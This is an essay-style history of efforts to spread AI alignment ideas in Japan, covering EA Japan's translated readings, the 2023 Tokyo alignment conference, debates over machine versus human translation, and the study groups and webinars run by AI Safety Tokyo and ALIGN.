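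The review's advice on career routes has aged better than its list of employers. Researchers usually begin with a doctorate in machine learning, and the review suggests readers ask whether they could get into one of the top five graduate schools. Engineers can manage with a master's degree or industry experience. The review gives the examples of Daniel Ziegler, who left a doctoral programme at Stanford, prepared for interviews for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who had no degree.

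For someone in Japan, following most of this advice meant emigrating. The review mentions no Japanese university, company or research institute. China is the only Asian country it discusses, and it expresses hope that more people there will work on AI safety. The test based on the top five graduate schools is little help to University of Tokyo students, who would not know whether it applied to them. The organisation that offered personal career advice worked in English.

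Two of its suggestions could have worked without a move abroad. One is to join an AI team that does not specialise in safety, interest colleagues in safety and perhaps become a manager who can prioritise it. Japan has plenty of such teams. The other is to enter from neuroscience, especially computational neuroscience, where some people would need no further training, according to the review. This second route suited Japan unusually well because Kanai's company, Araya, worked in both fields.

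The translation does not mention Araya or AI Safety Tokyo, though both were already active. EA Japan's members were well placed to know what existed locally. Masayuki Nagai, who helped organise the group's student conference that March, was at RIKEN, the institute where Takahashi worked. A paragraph on whom to contact in Tokyo would probably have been more useful than the entire list of foreign employers. EA Japan may have given this information in class, but readers who found the page on their own did not get it.

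In English, ARC described its aim as an "end-to-end" alignment strategy that companies could adopt immediately and that would "scale gracefully" to future systems. In the Japanese, the strategy is 徹底した ("thorough"), and companies can introduce it while future systems are vigorously expanding. The translation loses ARC's main point, that a method that works on today's models should keep working as they grow.

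The translation describes DeepMind, which was trying to build artificial general intelligence, as developing 一般的なAI. That phrase suggests ordinary AI, whereas the established Japanese term for general AI is 汎用AI. Another sentence in the review mentions experience useful for future projects in 安全保障, the normal word for national security, where Todd must have meant safety.

アライメント (alignment) appears once in the Japanese text, unexplained, in the sentence about ARC's strategy. Elsewhere the translator describes ARC and Redwood as trying to make the interests of AI systems and people coincide. This wording is understandable, but it suggests a negotiation between two parties, and newcomers would not learn that the loanword refers to the same work. Readers who already knew the field in English, and so least needed a translation, could have worked out what all of these passages meant.

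### Readers and translators

The translations attracted almost no response on the forum itself. Ninety of EA Japan's 93 posts have five points or fewer. Of the other three, William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, from January 2024, has 47 points. A text on giving by the charity evaluator GiveWell and one of the two copies of the career guide's twelfth part have nine each. Only two posts have comments, with two each. Of the eight AI texts, seven have two points and one has three, and none has comments.

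Even these scores may overstate how many forum readers voted. The forum automatically counts a vote from whoever publishes a post, and that vote carries more weight as the person's standing rises. Most posts from July 2023 have one point, while most from August 2023 have two or three. The automatic vote alone could explain this increase, which is unlikely to reflect a sudden change in readers' tastes.

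EA Japan probably used the forum to store the texts. It uploaded them in batches, with timed exercises and a note describing one of them as teaching material. The index links to a separate EA Japan website. Both the career review and Clarke's overview carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone republish them with credit. If participants received links from a teacher, most would have had no reason to open a forum account and vote.

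In that case enrolment matters most, but no figures for the Japanese course appear to be public. The participants were probably students. Effective Altruism Japan (2023) advertised its March conference in Shibuya, in Japanese and English, to students interested in effective altruism, and said that places were limited. Nagai organised it with Ameema Talat of the University of Tokyo and Anneke Pogarell of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

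As a rough comparison, *German EA Intro Program Report Summer 2023 and before* lists 20, 25, 10, 70, 75 and 85 active participants in six successive rounds of a similar course in Germany. A group as small as EA Japan could hardly have taught as many people as the later German rounds did, and a few dozen participants a year would have been a good result. Other people may have found the pages through a search engine or had their browser translate the English handbook, which a commenter on *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers* noted was easy to do.

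The translators are anonymous. Neither the career review nor Clarke's overview credits one, and the note above Ord's chapter thanks only the author. There were probably several translators, since the career review uses the polite です・ます style while Clarke's overview uses the plain style of reports and essays. The translations seem to have been checked only lightly. Clarke's footnotes are still in English, and the chapter from *The Precipice* misspells Epicurus in Japanese three times after spelling it correctly once.

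## The March 2023 Tokyo conference and the argument over how to reach Japanese readers

Conjecture and Araya organised the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023, four months before EA Japan began posting its course readings in earnest. Forty-eight people attended in person and another 17 joined online. On the opening day, a LessWrong member, Shoka Kadoi, asked how to spread alignment in Japan. The replies, and a second discussion about a month later, contain much of the public argument over whether alignment writing was worth translating.

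### The programme

Conjecture and Araya wanted to connect alignment researchers from the United States and Britain with Japanese AI researchers and entrepreneurs, because the two groups had mostly worked without contact. Conjecture's staff had found Japanese researchers receptive on earlier visits. They hoped the weekend would, at best, start a conversation about alignment that people in Japan would continue on their own. More realistically, they hoped to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on the problem.

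The programme had four half-day parts. The organisers streamed the first morning online. Kanai talked with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk. Adam Shimi then introduced alignment, and another session surveyed Japanese research on AI safety. In the afternoon, small groups held technical discussions. Participants gave their own talks on the second morning, and in the last part they met in groups to draft research proposals, discuss careers and funding, and find ways to stay in touch.

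Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, was due to explain the arguments for misalignment. Japanese researchers could therefore hear in person an argument whose technical form EA Japan's readings later omitted. The two Japanese speakers named in the programme for that morning had chosen to discuss what kind of mind a machine might have, rather than whether it will do what people intend. Hiroshi Yamakawa, of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, offered a talk on "digital sapience", and Kanai offered one on consciousness and intelligence. The American philosopher Rob Long was to speak on a related subject, AI sentience.

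The organisers also wrote a short memo in English and Japanese on the difference between AI safety and AI alignment, for Japanese participants to read beforehand. They thought people in Japan already discussed AI safety but had paid very little attention to alignment. The memo and an interview with Kanai in the Japanese edition of *Wired* seem to be the only Japanese texts firmly linked to the conference.

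### The grant

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, gave Conjecture $72,827 for the event, according to the fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That is about $1,500 for each person who attended in Tokyo, and about three times Open Philanthropy's average part-time translation grant. Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so the same American donor helped pay for both the conference and EA Japan's translations.

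Caleb Parikh, who assessed the application, knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. The plan was to persuade talented people already working on AI to take up safety, and to introduce them to possible collaborators. The Japanese invitees were mostly senior people who led laboratories, held postdoctoral positions or had senior technical jobs in companies.

Parikh approved of the American and British guests but found the Japanese ones harder to judge because the Japanese AI scene was unfamiliar. Parikh also had reservations about Conjecture's leadership, and suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the conference without the grant and would now spend that money on something less useful. Because of these doubts, Parikh rated the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but called that discount unreliable.

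Like Rose and Waldmann with their list of texts to translate, Parikh knew the English-speaking side well and the Japanese audience hardly at all.

### What participants reported

The organisers surveyed participants afterwards, and 91% of those who answered said they would recommend the conference to a friend. Respondents rated meeting people as its most valuable part. Nearly all the respondents from Japan said they now knew more about alignment. When the organisers asked how the event had affected their thinking, a majority expressed urgency and concern and wanted to direct their research towards the problem. Western participants found the weekend less helpful, and one found it not helpful at all. This is unsurprising, since the event opened with an introduction to their own field.

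These results are encouraging but weak. The organisers gave percentages without the number of answers, although 91% requires at least 11. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and they were answering their hosts, who had paid some people's travel costs. Wanting to change research topic just after a conference is also much easier than changing it. Attendees were presumably already more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

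The audience was also less Japanese than the organisers had wanted. Some researchers from Takahashi's institute, RIKEN, declined because it had an internal event on the same weekend. Conjecture learned of the clash a few weeks after sending the invitations. Of the attendees, 27 came from Japan and 21 from the West.

Some participants had trouble with the ideas. The organisers blamed differences in language and in "ontology", by which they seem to have meant the basic concepts that people bring to a subject. They planned to use less technical language next time and to rework the slides that led from the history of AI to alignment. They suggested that culture also contributed, because Japan was more optimistic about technology than the West and ideas with roots in Buddhism and Shinto led people to expect that a superintelligence would be conscious and aligned by default.

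A LessWrong reader agreed enthusiastically and pointed to Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* stories, which are more often about civil rights for robots than about robots that turn on people. The organisers welcomed the examples and admitted that they had only had intuitions before. But comics that began in the 1950s are poor evidence of what a machine learning professor expected in 2023. The survey also fits the theory badly, because two days of talks should not have left most respondents worried if such assumptions were deeply held.

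There were also simpler obstacles. Many of the Japanese participants were presumably following an unfamiliar argument in a second language, and the audio-visual equipment was a last-minute purchase that Conjecture later regretted. Using better microphones and an interpreter would have been a cheap way to test the cultural theory.

### The Slack channel and the missing translations

Anneke Pogarell, Moon Nagai and other participants set up a Slack channel called AI Alignment Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members, more than half of whom had not attended the conference. Moon Nagai is probably the Masayuki Nagai who organised EA Japan's student conference with Pogarell the same month. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and Conjecture began talks with two others about research projects. This nominally met the organisers' more realistic hope, but they still could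 not tell whether they had started a lasting conversation. They thought Conjecture should probably not run more such events if they had not.

They also reported that some participants had begun translating alignment texts into Japanese. They named neither the translators nor the texts, and no public translation appears to credit the conference. The obvious candidates are the AI readings that EA Japan posted that August. Pogarell and Nagai were active in both communities, and five months would have been enough time to translate them.

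However, EA Japan was translating a whole course, which is enough to explain the choice of texts even without the conference. The Japanese version of Todd's career review, for example, does not mention the conference. The volunteers may have joined EA Japan, circulated drafts on Slack, or stopped after a few pages.

Money could have helped them continue, but Open Philanthropy introduced its twenty-hour minimum ten days after the conference ended. A researcher inspired by the conference to translate in the evenings therefore no longer qualified.

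### Whether Japan was worth the effort

In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, Kadoi suggested holding the discussion in both English and Japanese, then asked the question in Japanese. One reader replied that progress towards transformative AI seemed to be coming from the United States, and asked whether enough people in Japan worked on anything similar to justify a special effort. Another reader had wondered the same about several languages, arguing that crossing each cultural gap takes a lot of work and resources are limited, so someone should estimate the value of working in Japanese, Russian and Chinese before assigning people to any of them.

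The argument assumes that alignment research matters mainly where companies build the most advanced systems. That is reasonable for policy, because Japanese law does not bind a laboratory in California, but much less convincing for technical work, since that laboratory could use a good method from Tokyo as easily as one from Berkeley.

A third reader speculated that if Japanese academics were less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones, the ideas might return to America with new respectability, because people are more open to strange ideas from another culture. This reader also noted that Kadoi seemed to live in Japan and so had more opportunity to promote alignment there than elsewhere.

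That last remark answers much of the objection, because a volunteer in Osaka who translates an essay is not giving up a job at an American laboratory to do it. The objection applies more to the foreign guests. Conjecture counted two days of each participant's time among the resources its conference used, and considered the time of experienced alignment researchers especially valuable.

English-speaking readers also had little information for judging Japan's importance. In May 2023 someone asked on LessWrong, *What's the state of AI safety in Japan?*, having seen no discussion of it. One reply mentioned the conference and recordings of some of its talks. Its author otherwise knew only that Japan focused less on deep learning and was trying to build systems that were less of a black box.

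### The case for translating introductions

One person who replied to Kadoi wanted Japanese AI scientists to introduce alignment to their colleagues. The respondent said the scientists would need good material, and that someone should translate it because the best was in English. The respondent's first choice was a passage on AI risk from *The Precipice*, and the second was a post of lessons from conversations with more than 100 academics. The respondent added that people in America and Britain would have loved to have these ten years earlier.

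The plan sensibly relies on scientists to approach their colleagues, who will probably take an unfamiliar warning more seriously from another scientist than from a foreign website. But it justifies translation less than it seems to, because the scientists making the introductions can read English, and so can most of the colleagues they would approach. A Japanese text becomes more useful later, when those colleagues want something to give their students or managers. The reader also judged the texts by what would have helped in America and Britain, and nobody had yet tried them on Japanese scientists.

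A commenter on the conference announcement made a better argument for translation, worrying that a language barrier would favour Japan's best linguists over its best mathematicians. If an event or a literature exists only in English, it draws people who are comfortable in English, and that comfort may have little to do with the ability to solve technical problems. The argument has some force even in a field whose members all read papers in English, because a paper with familiar notation is easier to read than forty pages of informal argument full of jokes and private vocabulary.

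The reader who recommended the introductions also acknowledged that some people in America and Britain wanted to tell as many people as possible about alignment, while others feared that publicity would encourage more people to race to build AI first. Nobody seems to have raised Todd's objection to early translation, that a bad first impression is hard to undo, though it would have been another reason for care.

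### The browser argument

The second discussion, on introductions for Japanese speakers, probably took place in mid-April, since one participant referred to GPT-4 as about a month old. Domenic, a member of AI Safety Tokyo, denied that a lack of machine translation was holding the field back in Japan, because Japanese people could already translate any page in their browsers. Domenic argued that posting machine translations would be counterproductive, since it would signal how little the posters were willing to invest. Domenic thought more human translation might make a difference, but that professionals should judge whether machines were good enough to help the translators.

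The argument makes two independent claims, one about access and one about respect. A carefully checked Japanese text would be more accurate than a poor browser translation, and even if browser translation were perfect, readers might still take a human translation as a sign that somebody considered them worth the trouble. Domenic did not say which benefit mattered more. The distinction became important as the software improved, because better software removes the first benefit but not the second.

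According to one participant, in spring 2023 Google Translate gave straightforward results, while GPT-4 wrote more natural Japanese that was more often wrong. The participant expected this judgement to go out of date quickly.

*How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* includes an example of machine translation from the same spring. The reader who recommended the two introductions did not speak Japanese and asked ChatGPT to translate the reply. The English version describes the passage from *The Precipice* as the best thing to show people who are meeting AI alignment for the first time, but the Japanese describes it as the best post for people who are introducing AI alignment for the first time. The English also recommends telling Japanese AI scientists about alignment. The Japanese omits the recommendation and awkwardly states that everyone agrees on their knowing about it. A patient reader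 could still have followed most of the reply. EA Japan's human translators made errors that were about as serious that summer.

### The missing explanation

Another member of AI Safety Tokyo agreed with Domenic and added that Japan lacked any attempt to explain why Anglo-American views on AI were relevant there. The member wrote that English-speaking writers might think the question obviously did not need asking, "which just closes the loop". This member may have been Harold, a founder of the group who appears in the earlier thread, but that is unconfirmed.

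A writer who believes that AI could kill everyone sees no reason to explain why this matters in Japan, because "everyone" includes the Japanese. A Japanese reader sees Americans arguing about American companies and assumes the argument mainly concerns Americans. The writer then hears that there is little interest in Japan and takes this as a sign that Japan is unimportant, as some people who replied to Kadoi did. The misunderstanding continues because neither of them raises the question of why AI risk matters in Japan.

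The writer is right that an argument about extinction does not logically need a Japanese premise, and adding one might make the danger look like a matter of national interest. But a reader who accepts the argument still needs to know what somebody in Japan could do about it. EA Japan's readings, with their British figures and foreign employers, gave little help with that. This need favours adaptation, even if translation were perfect and cost nothing.

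The claim's weakness is that nobody had compared a translated essay with one that began from Japanese concerns. It rested on the experience of people who had tried to interest others in Tokyo in AI alignment. They were better placed to judge than most LessWrong readers, but they mainly met people willing to attend meetings in English.

### Abstract and concrete arguments

Harold, a New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years, had made a related case in reply to Kadoi. He suspected that abstract arguments for AI safety would never gain a foothold in Japan without a context. Machine translation was making it less important whether the arguments appeared in English or Japanese.

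In Harold's account, abstract and contextual reasoning start from the same standard premises about AI. Abstract reasoning leads to a narrow conclusion, such as a small probability of one very specific disaster, which calls for urgent prevention. Contextual reasoning leads to a broad conclusion that people accept easily, such as a high probability of social disruption, which calls for gathering information. Japan, and perhaps most of the world, reasoned contextually. Harold preferred Japan's "agile governance", which tries to adjust rules as the technology changes, to the specific laws on bias and biometrics that the European Union was writing.

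Colin Rowat, an economist in Tokyo formerly at the University of Birmingham, supported a "grounded" approach. Over the weekend, presumably at the conference, Rowat had met nobody who had developed or run a system on which lives depended, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Many of the conversations had therefore felt like a "glass bead game", the refined but useless pursuit in Hermann Hesse's novel. Rowat thought, "perhaps naively", that grounded arguments should do well in Japan because the country was famously averse to risk.

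Rowat's and Harold's proposals differ, although Harold replied that they were saying the same thing. Rowat wanted to involve people with experience of dangerous machinery, which might improve the argument as well as its reception. An engineer who has analysed reactor failures could tell alignment researchers which of their worries have precedents and which safeguards tend to fail. Harold wanted to present existing arguments through situations that people recognise, which could make the arguments more persuasive without making them better.

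Harold also expected the two ways of reasoning to lead to similar actions if the case for existential risk was sound, but this is doubtful. Someone who expects disruption can gather information, act, and correct mistakes later, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe. A Japanese official persuaded by the contextual argument might set up a monitoring committee and feel that this was enough. Someone who fears takeover would consider that a failure of communication, even if the official had received the message warmly.

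The generalisation about Japan also needs caution. Most of the conference's respondents became more concerned after a programme with plenty of abstract argument, and Watanabe's singular learning theory is among the most abstract research on AI. Harold's examples came from law and government, where a preference for context is more plausible, so the advice may suit Japanese officials better than Japanese researchers.

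Another reader in the thread thought events would soon settle the argument, because mainstream newspapers were beginning to cover AI risk and "the abstract risks are becoming more concrete". Chatbots were now widely available, so people writing in Japanese could use real examples and no longer had to choose between abstract argument and invented scenarios. The essays that EA Japan posted that summer had been written too early to include such examples.

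### English to Japanese by machine in 2025 and 2026

Domenic's claim about access was somewhat overstated in 2023 but close to true by 2025. The best evidence comes from WMT, an annual competition for machine translation systems, and does not concern alignment writing. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compares the systems' English-to-Japanese output by several automatic measures, one of which uses GPT-4.1 to judge the translations.

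| System | Overall rank score (lower is better) | GPT-4.1's score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 89.7 |
| Claude 4 | 5.7 | 86.3 |
| ONLINE-B | 6.1 | 80.0 |

The first-place system has only 7 billion parameters, so good translation into Japanese no longer required a very large model. ONLINE-B is an online translation service that the competition keeps anonymous. Its lower score matters for the browser argument because a reader who clicks "translate" may get a similar service rather than the best language model. The scores call for some caution because GPT-4.1 judged a contest in which it also competed.

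The ranking compares machines with one another. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) compared human and machine translations, using three years of *WMT* campaigns in which experts had marked errors in both. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. English to Japanese was not included. The closest pair was Japanese to Chinese, where the human translation came second of fifteen and 32% of its segments contained at least one error.

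These results suggest that machine translation overtook ordinary professional translation at about the time EA Japan was finishing its work, and they make it harder to assume that a human version is the accurate one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in a reference translation with other names, none of the automatic measures reliably detected the change. A high automatic score is therefore poor assurance that the names in a list of research organisations are correct.

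Style has improved less than accuracy. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) rates translations on five qualities. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, scored 5.44 for cultural adaptation into Japanese and 4.81 for naturalness, its lowest mark of the five. It scored higher in Japanese than in Spanish on every quality, but lower than in Chinese, so Japanese does not seem unusually difficult for it. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test for Japanese and English, has a language model compare translations in pairs because its designers reasoned that developers now mostly need to know which of two good versions is better.

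*Translating everything with LLMs* reports the closest test on alignment writing, a small one in which Claude Sonnet 4 translated a long essay on AI risk, "Keep the Future Human", into seventeen languages, including Japanese, for about $45 in total. The model first wrote a glossary and then translated a chapter at a time. Readers of the Polish, French and Greek versions found them mostly accurate but awkward or lifeless. Nobody reported on the Japanese version. The word "alignment" caused problems in several languages. Where a language had a Wikipedia article on AI alignment, the model usually chose the article's term, so people's earlier choices of vocabulary still influenced the translation. *Translating everything with LLMs* concludes that a glossary compiled by people would help a great deal, but that translations that were also well written seemed much further off. That judgement was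 about a 2025 model and may no longer hold for later ones.

Japanese users of machine translation had worried about specialist vocabulary from the start. In March 2023, nishio, a developer at the software company Cybozu, set up a system that translated a large collection of notes into English every day. But in a talk that year, nishio warned against relying on machine translation, because there was no guarantee that it would handle technical terms and a company's internal vocabulary correctly. Alignment writing uses many such terms. A model can correctly translate "schemer" as a person who plots, but the reader may still not know that Cotra uses the word for a particular kind of AI.

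Human translators therefore still add something, but their role has changed. Willison (2025) describes a professional translator who tells several language models what a text is for and what tone it needs, picks the best sentences from their versions, and revises the result with help from Claude. The translator contributes knowledge of the audience, which critics in 2023 found missing from alignment writing in Japanese. Domenic's position mostly still holds, since a raw machine translation adds almost nothing to what the browser provides, but a person who knows both the field and its Japanese readers can now produce a good version in far less time than in 2023.

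### Finding, trusting and discussing a text

Browser translation works only on a page that somebody has already opened. A student in Nagoya who has never heard of AI alignment will not look for Cotra's essay, and a search in Japanese mostly returns pages in Japanese. That student could come across EA Japan's version, whatever its faults, but would probably never open the English page for a browser to translate. The main gap in Domenic's argument is the assumption that anyone with a translation tool has also found the text.

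Evidence from 2026 supports the distinction. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen reports that many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn about AI risk but do not have enough material in Japanese. Koskinen was seeking money for Japanese organisations and so had reason to emphasise the shortage. Excellent machine translation had been available to all of these decision-makers for at least a year. They may not know which English pages to open, or they may think they cannot cite a browser's translation in a meeting. Either explanation would mean that access was no longer the main problem.

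Readers' trust in a text depends partly on who vouches for it. Domenic thought careful human work would show readers respect, but readers can see that work only if somebody signs it. EA Japan's versions were anonymous, so a sceptical engineer could not look up whoever was responsible or write to them about a strange sentence. Readers would have trusted a version more if a known Japanese researcher had checked and introduced it, even if a machine had written the first draft. The reader who wanted Japanese scientists to introduce the texts had recognised this, although the proposal treated that wish as a reason to translate more.

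Contact with other people may matter most. The conference's participants valued meeting people above any of the talks, and most members of the Slack channel joined without having attended. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a research engineer who teaches a technical safety course in Tokyo, argues that until recently the biggest obstacle in countries such as Japan was a lack of shared technical context. The engineer now considers the absence of a national strategy more serious. Readers can learn some of that context alone, but they need other people to point out what they have misunderstood.

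Kadoi returned to the thread about a year and a half after asking the question, apologising for the delay and for not being fluent in English. Kadoi credited DeepL with the translation in the English text of the reply, and Claude in the Japanese text. By then, Japanese researchers were discussing alignment through ALIGN on Slack, mainly in Japanese. Kadoi asked LessWrong's readers to do what people in Japan usually did and put a Japanese article through a translator, read it and comment.

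## Study groups and a first course: ALIGN in Japanese, AI Safety Tokyo in English

ALIGN's members discussed alignment mainly in Japanese, while AI Safety Tokyo held its *benkyoukai* (study group) in English and directed people to ALIGN if they preferred Japanese. Its notice telling them this is in Japanese and uses the verb form 行ってしまいます, which conveys mild regret that the meetings are in English.

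The two groups also cooperated. ALIGN was a partner in TAIS 2024, a technical AI safety conference that AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research held in Tokyo in April 2024, according to *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024). One of the four people Rogers counts as recruits from the study group's first year later worked closely with ALIGN.

### AI Safety Tokyo's seminars

AI Safety Tokyo met 47 times in its first year, with between 4 and 13 people at each session and an average of seven. Fifty-two people came at least once, and 31 of them came again. These figures are the group's own, and they imply that the 31 attended about ten sessions each on average. At roughly two hours a session, they spent far longer there than anyone needed to read the eight AI texts that EA Japan translated. Rogers personally paid the group's costs for the year.

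The group later moved to monthly meetings. By 2025 another 54 people had attended, but only 16 of them more than once. Newcomers had fewer chances to return when meetings were monthly, so they were not necessarily less interested. Average attendance stayed at seven even after Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024.

Most participants were in mid-career, and they came from organizations including Google, Amazon, Rakuten, the University of Tokyo and RIKEN. Rogers thought that mid-career people could contribute more than students if they changed jobs, but that they worried more about job security. The group's website names 29 members and guests, including a technology lawyer, a data privacy consultant and several software engineers. Only four of the 29 have Japanese names, which suggests that the seminar drew heavily on Tokyo's international residents, though names are a crude guide to first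 language.

The organisers aimed sessions at interested technical laypeople and assumed no knowledge of the field. They compared the meetings to seminars for an introductory safety course that the participant's university did not yet offer. A presenter might therefore have had to explain a new interpretability paper to both a physicist and a lawyer, which is a kind of adaptation even without translation.

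Japanese speakers could also join informal afternoons that AI Safety Tokyo announced around spring 2023, in Japanese and English, with coffee, snacks and prepared questions. The questions for one of them, in the group's *Interested in AI Safety?*, start with what people had used GPT for and how reliable they had found it, then move on to mass misinformation, unemployment and the open letter calling for a pause in research on human-level AI. The discussion therefore started with a chatbot that participants had probably tried, whereas the readings EA Japan used that summer were written before ChatGPT.

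### What the seminars covered

The public list of sessions has 30 entries, from about spring 2024 to autumn 2025, so the first year is missing. Nine are masterclasses for business people on subjects such as copyright and synthetic data, organised with the short-lived AI Industry Foundation, and two are on general machine learning. Rogers reports 14 masterclasses, so the list is incomplete even for the period it covers.

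The other 19 concern AI safety broadly. The table groups them by main subject. Most entries have no date, so the years are inferred from the order of the entries and the papers' publication dates.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens inside models | 3 | 2 |
| Forecasts, scenarios and self-improving AI | 1 | 3 |
| Governance and law | 2 | 1 |
| Behaviour and misuse of current language models | 1 | 2 |
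| Goals and behaviour of AI agents in general | 2 | 1 |
| Consciousness | 1 | 0 |

The apparent turn towards forecasts may mean little, because the numbers are so small and three much-discussed pieces happened to appear within a few months of each other in 2025. They were *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027; "Gradual Disempowerment", which argues that people could slowly lose control of society without a takeover; and a paper on a system that rewrites its own code.

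The seminar also discussed criticism. In 2024 participants read about sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding the internal "features" that a language model uses to represent concepts. Anthropic had shown that turning up one such feature made its model Claude bring every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the organisers asked why nobody could simply set a model to "be moral" in the same way. At a later session the group discussed "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", which disputes most of the ways interpretability research is supposed to help. In early 2025 they read an update from Anthropic reporting that features often fail to activate even when the concept is present. This partly answers the organisers' question, since a morality feature that missed many relevant cases would be a poor safeguard. Regular participants could follow the problem through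 all three meetings, whereas EA Japan's AI unit had no criticism of its main argument and no later additions.

The seminar was also much faster than the translators. "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's account of how Claude plans and reasons internally, came out on 27 March 2025, and the group discussed it on 16 April. It discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner's long forecast *Situational Awareness* a month after publication and "Gradual Disempowerment" after nearly five months. The shortest delay among EA Japan's dated AI texts was a year. A presenter only has to understand a paper well enough to lead a discussion, without polishing a text for publication.

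Only one of the 19 sessions was clearly about a forum post, the essay against interpretability, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2023. Most of the others covered papers, company reports and texts with their own websites. So by 2024 an English-speaking group in Tokyo could keep up with the field while reading little of the forum writing that the translation programme had set out to spread. The missing 2023 list might look different, especially since Yudkowsky was one of that year's four guest lecturers.

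### ALIGN's Slack, study groups and webinars

Takahashi counted about 100 active members in ALIGN's Slack workspace in June 2024. A year later Hayashi put the community at more than 290. The network had probably grown, but by less than the difference between these figures, because the later one is not limited to active members.

The workspace may have grown out of the Slack channel that participants in the March 2023 conference set up. Kanai was involved in both the conference and ALIGN, so some continuity seems likely. But ALIGN could equally have started a new workspace and invited many of the same people, and nobody involved appears to have said which happened.

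Kadoi reported that researchers from various fields discussed alignment there from many angles, including existential risk. By mid-2024 ALIGN also had study groups on mechanistic interpretability, AI governance and Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that aims for mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. AI Safety Tokyo also covered interpretability and governance. No reading lists or attendance figures for ALIGN's groups appear to be public. The groups may have ended by 2026, when Koskinen listed ALIGN's approach as monthly panel talks and raising awareness among researchers, without mentioning study groups, and put its budget at nearly zero.

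The webinars are better documented. Typically, a foreign researcher spoke for 45 minutes and took audience questions for ten. The hosts published notices in Japanese and English.

| Webinar | Speaker | Subject | Listed attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tan Zhi Xuan | Pluralism in AI alignment | 22 |
| 13 | Allison Duettmann | Favouring technologies that improve safety | 35 |
| 14 | Vanessa Kosoy | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | 61 |

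The attendance figures come from the event pages and may count everyone who registered. ALIGN held Tan's webinar jointly with the project AI Alignment Talk from Japan. ALIGN was a Japanese-language community, but it heard its foreign guests in English. For the January 2025 talk by Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, ALIGN (2025) announced that the speech and slides would be in English but people could ask questions in Japanese. ALIGN used the same arrangement for Kosoy.

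This arrangement helps people who understand spoken English but hesitate to speak it, though it does little for anyone who would have needed Kosoy's talk in Japanese. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs about the world without giving its own point of view special status. A 45-minute introduction to it must have been hard to follow in a second language.

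The talk still had the largest listed audience of the three. This is mild evidence against Harold's 2023 claim that abstract arguments for AI safety would never gain a foothold in Japan without context. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the audience was Japanese, but the talk was online, in English, and at 9 p.m. Tokyo time, which is a convenient hour in Europe.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, spoke at an ALIGN webinar in about June 2024. Yamakawa asked how to explain an "intelligence explosion" to ordinary people, who find the idea hard to grasp. Kidd recommended translating two English reports on the subject into Japanese. Kidd also recommended calling the process a "feedback loop", a change that a faithful translation could not make, because the term suggests something that speeds up gradually. The host, Ryuichi Maruyama, said that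 few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment and that ALIGN therefore had a role in attracting more.

### The course announced for July 2024

ALIGN's most ambitious plan for attracting them was an introductory course on alignment, which Takahashi announced for 10 July 2024 as the first in Japanese. During Kidd's webinar, Maruyama called it an AI Safety Fundamentals course, using the name of BlueDot's programme, which had grown out of the alignment curriculum on Open Philanthropy's list of texts worth translating.

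BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022. Its June 2024 alignment course began with what AI might do in the coming years and what AI safety is. Participants then studied how developers train models using people's or other AIs' judgements of the models' answers. Next, they studied scalable oversight (the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check) and mechanistic interpretability.

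BlueDot also made the course easy for others to run. *Template Session Plans* (2024) has activities that a facilitator can paste into each group's document, and anyone running the course independently could contact the organisers. A teacher in Tokyo could have translated the activities, led the discussion in Japanese and let participants read the texts in English or with a browser's translation tool. That would have taken much less work than translating the readings.

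It is unknown whether ALIGN did this. The syllabus, teachers and enrolment do not appear to be public, and there appears to be no public evidence of a second round. Maruyama hoped to expand the course, so the lack of evidence may mean that it did not continue, or that ALIGN organised later rounds on Slack and saw no need to advertise.

ALIGN may have been the first to offer a taught course devoted to alignment, but Japanese speakers had studied much the same material before. According to Rogers, Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan was running an online study group in Japanese called Alignment 101/201 before April 2024. BlueDot's programme had used the same numbers for its introductory and advanced alignment courses, so Nagai probably followed them. AI Safety Tokyo lists Nagai as Masayuki "Moon" Nagai, which confirms that the same person helped organise EA Japan's student conference and set up the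 2023 Slack channel. EA Japan's written course also had an AI unit in 2023.

One earlier adaptation is public, a set of Japanese slides that Yutaro Hori published on 23 December 2023 as 技術面から見るAIセーフティ ("AI safety from a technical perspective"). The slides are based on the introduction and first four sessions of BlueDot's course and mention no connection to ALIGN. Their ten references are all in English and range from Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" to papers on how models improve with size and how people can train them by comparing their behaviour. EA Japan's readings had omitted this technical material four months earlier.

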